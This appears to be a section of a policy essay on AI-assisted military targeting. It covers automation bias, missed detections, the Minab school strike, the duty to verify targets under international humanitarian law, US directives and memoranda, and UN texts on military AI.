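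Considering alternatives does not reliably improve judgment. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel reported an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method for testing evidence against several explanations. These analysts skipped some of its steps. The experiment found mixed evidence that the method reduced their tendency to favour one explanation, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent. Software that displays the alternatives might do better than a manual procedure. But it can display only what it has kept, so it could bring back a target from the bottom of the list, but not a launcher whose box the detector had deleted.

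Showing the age and source of each record would address the fault behind the Minab strike. Marta Bo, a researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), says such platforms can already flag old data and prompt users to check a newer image. Visible warnings may not be enough, since commanders reportedly approved some Iranian targets that carried them. A stricter design would block approval of an old record until someone had opened a recent image and entered its date.

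Analysts also have to keep target records current. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a documentary that internal rules required a review of fully developed targets every three to five years but that staff fell far behind. If there were 10,000 such targets and each review took a day, a four-year cycle would occupy about ten analysts. Reviewing 300,000 potential targets at the same rate would take about 300 analysts. A staff of ten seems manageable for a country that might go to war, but the need for 300 explains why most sites on a long list stay unchecked.

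Keeping raw data makes it possible to find what the filter missed, as the hotel footage did in Talbert's exercise. Drones usually have enough memory for this. At the rate given earlier, 37.5 megabytes a minute, a 256-gigabyte card holds about 114 hours of video. But the unit has to get the card back, and it loses the recordings when the enemy shoots a drone down. A log of rejected detections and the thresholds in use takes much less space and could be sent by radio. The log would help investigators, but it would not include objects that the detector never picked up.

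The most direct remedy for errors of omission is to reserve time for unflagged material. The two analysts could open 300 discarded tiles in their spare 2.5 hours. If they chose the tiles at random, they would have only about a 2 percent chance of opening one with a launcher, while 300 tiles from just below the threshold should include about two with launchers. They could do better still by using a radio signal or another sensor's report to choose which tiles to open.

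Reminding analysts to look beyond the alerts is probably not enough. In the experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. If the duty roster sets aside fixed hours for looking beyond the alerts, analysts don't have to remember the advice. Those hours may also preserve the skill of searching raw data, which Warren and colleagues want the Air Force to protect with a formal plan and special training datasets. They warn of "tool fatigue" among analysts, which is a reason not to introduce all eight safeguards at once.

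### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States and Iran have not ratified the treaty. But customary law, which binds states without a treaty, imposes the same duty, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

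"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of military and humanitarian considerations. The duty therefore sets no minimum number of minutes, sources or reviewers. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that as fast, AI-assisted targeting becomes normal, militaries will consider fewer checks feasible. The technology could also make more checks feasible, since planners have less excuse for not looking at a recent picture if a platform can call one up in seconds. Bo argues that if the Minab planners used a platform with outdated data, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

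The treaty also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school or house is not in military use. This presumption works only if the person deciding whether to attack knows about the doubt. A planner who sees only the label "naval facility" on the map has no apparent reason to doubt it, even if an analyst's note in another system contradicts it.

A central question in the Minab case is whether commanders are responsible for knowledge buried elsewhere in their organisation. Woodcock and Dorsey think the analysts' warnings indicate that commanders should have known of the risk. Bo points out that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Human Rights Watch calls the strike a violation of the laws of war. All of them wrote before the Pentagon had released its findings, so they had to rely on press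 accounts of who knew what.

The duty protects civilians, so planners may have breached it if the filter ranked an image of children in a courtyard too low for anyone to open and they could feasibly have checked. Missing a launcher breaks no rule, because the duty doesn't protect an army's knowledge of the enemy.

### American policy

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic tests against an adaptive enemy and for displays that trained operators readily understand. But it excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". A reconnaissance drone and its detector therefore fall outside it, and on a plain reading the Maven Smart System does too.

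The boundary is awkward because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes functions such as cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected targets. The directive could therefore cover software inside a weapon but not the same software on a separate platform that sends targets to that weapon.

Even for weapons, the directive mainly addresses false alarms. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. Mistaking a tractor for a launcher can cause an unintended engagement, but overlooking a launcher causes no engagement.

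CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, as well as the drone or missile it commands. Software that leaves the final decision to a person would still not meet that definition.

Trump's order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), required the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending that summer, and no revised text appears to have been published since.

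The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) interprets the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum still contains some useful requirements. AI systems must be robust, which means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A detector that failed in snow would not meet that standard. The memorandum also requires common test methods and training on the limitations of AI, but it does not require anyone to measure missed detections or keep discarded data. Some of the resulting rules may be in a classified annex.

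Pentagon officials also approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check whether the new one specifies what a human reviewer must do.

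Congress may also add rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

#### Standards for intelligence reports

American intelligence agencies have had stricter rules for written analysis since long before Maven. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It lists the age of information as one factor in source quality. Directive 206, also from 2015, requires analytic reports to cite their sources.

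In the earlier warehouse example, these standards would have preserved the 2014 observation date, the analyst's "probably" and the fact that two records were copies. But the agencies wrote the standards for finished analytic reports, and it is not clear that they cover a detector's box, a ranked list or a symbol on a targeting map. An officer who acts directly on the map may never see the source description that an analyst has to include when citing Maven in a report.

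Directive 203 also gives analysts a scale of probability terms, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. An analyst could properly call an alert with a confidence score of 0.68 "likely" to be correct only after checking how often similar alerts had been right, even though 0.68 falls within that range.

### The Political Declaration and United Nations texts

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy deals more directly with how people use software. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under one clause, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Unlike Directive 3000.09, the clause covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems.

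The declaration is not legally binding, and training does nothing about options that the software has already removed.

United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced similar wording. Kahn and colleagues quote a provisional text from May 2025 that would have states "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than training, since detecting the bias could include testing reviewers with alerts known to be wrong. But the talks concern autonomous weapons, so the text would not clearly apply to a filter that only advises people. The negotiators work by consensus, so a single country can block a binding agreement.

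A December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in general affirms that international law applies and requests states' views. It is not binding and sets no standard for how a filter should work.

### When seconds count

Extra checks can be fatal when a missile is on its way. Talbert, who wants more friction in targeting, accepts that "slow can be dead" and would relax some safeguards for missile defence and attacks by drone swarms. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth similarly tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. CSIS warns that delay also carries a longer-term risk, because Russia learns from using autonomous systems in Ukraine while the United States deliberates.

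How much a delay costs depends on the target. Let *p* be the chance that a target is real, *c* the share of mistakes that a check catches, and *d* the chance that a real target escapes during the check. If *H* is the harm of a mistaken strike and *V* the value of destroying a real target, the check is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *H* > *p* × *d* × *V*

If launchers stay in one place for 30 minutes on average and leave at random times, a two-minute check lets about 6 percent escape and a ten-minute check lets about 28 percent escape. If 90 percent of the targets are real and the check catches half of the mistakes, the two-minute check is worthwhile when a mistaken strike is at least 1.2 times as bad as losing a launcher. If the ten-minute check catches no more mistakes, it is worthwhile only when a mistaken strike is at least about 5 times as bad.

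For a building, *d* is close to zero, so the check takes only staff time. Planners can also do much of this work before a war starts. With an incoming missile, a two-minute check may get the people making it killed.

Talbert therefore confines the heaviest safeguards to deliberate strikes, where a wrong decision may be irreversible. But commanders decide what counts as urgent. The Minab school was on a list of planned targets, but the pace of the campaign left little time to check each one. Woodcock and Dorsey cite an ambition within the Pentagon to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute check of each target would require 167 people working at once.

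Some checks on fast systems can be done in advance. Before an air-defence battery goes on duty, its officers can test it against decoys and friendly aircraft, and set the area and period in which it may fire. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to stop or prompt an operator for further input if they cannot keep to such limits. These checks add no delay once a missile is in the air, but they depend on officers foreseeing the conditions.

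Warning analysis usually allows more time, since preparations for an attack can last months. Israeli intelligence had the Hamas invasion plan for more than a year. Wrongly dismissing a warning is often the more dangerous error, so analysts should give a written reason when they reject one. An officer who called a report "imaginary" would have to record the assumption behind that judgment and the evidence that would change it. Colleagues could then compare later signs with that record, even on the night before an attack, when there is no time to redo the analysis.
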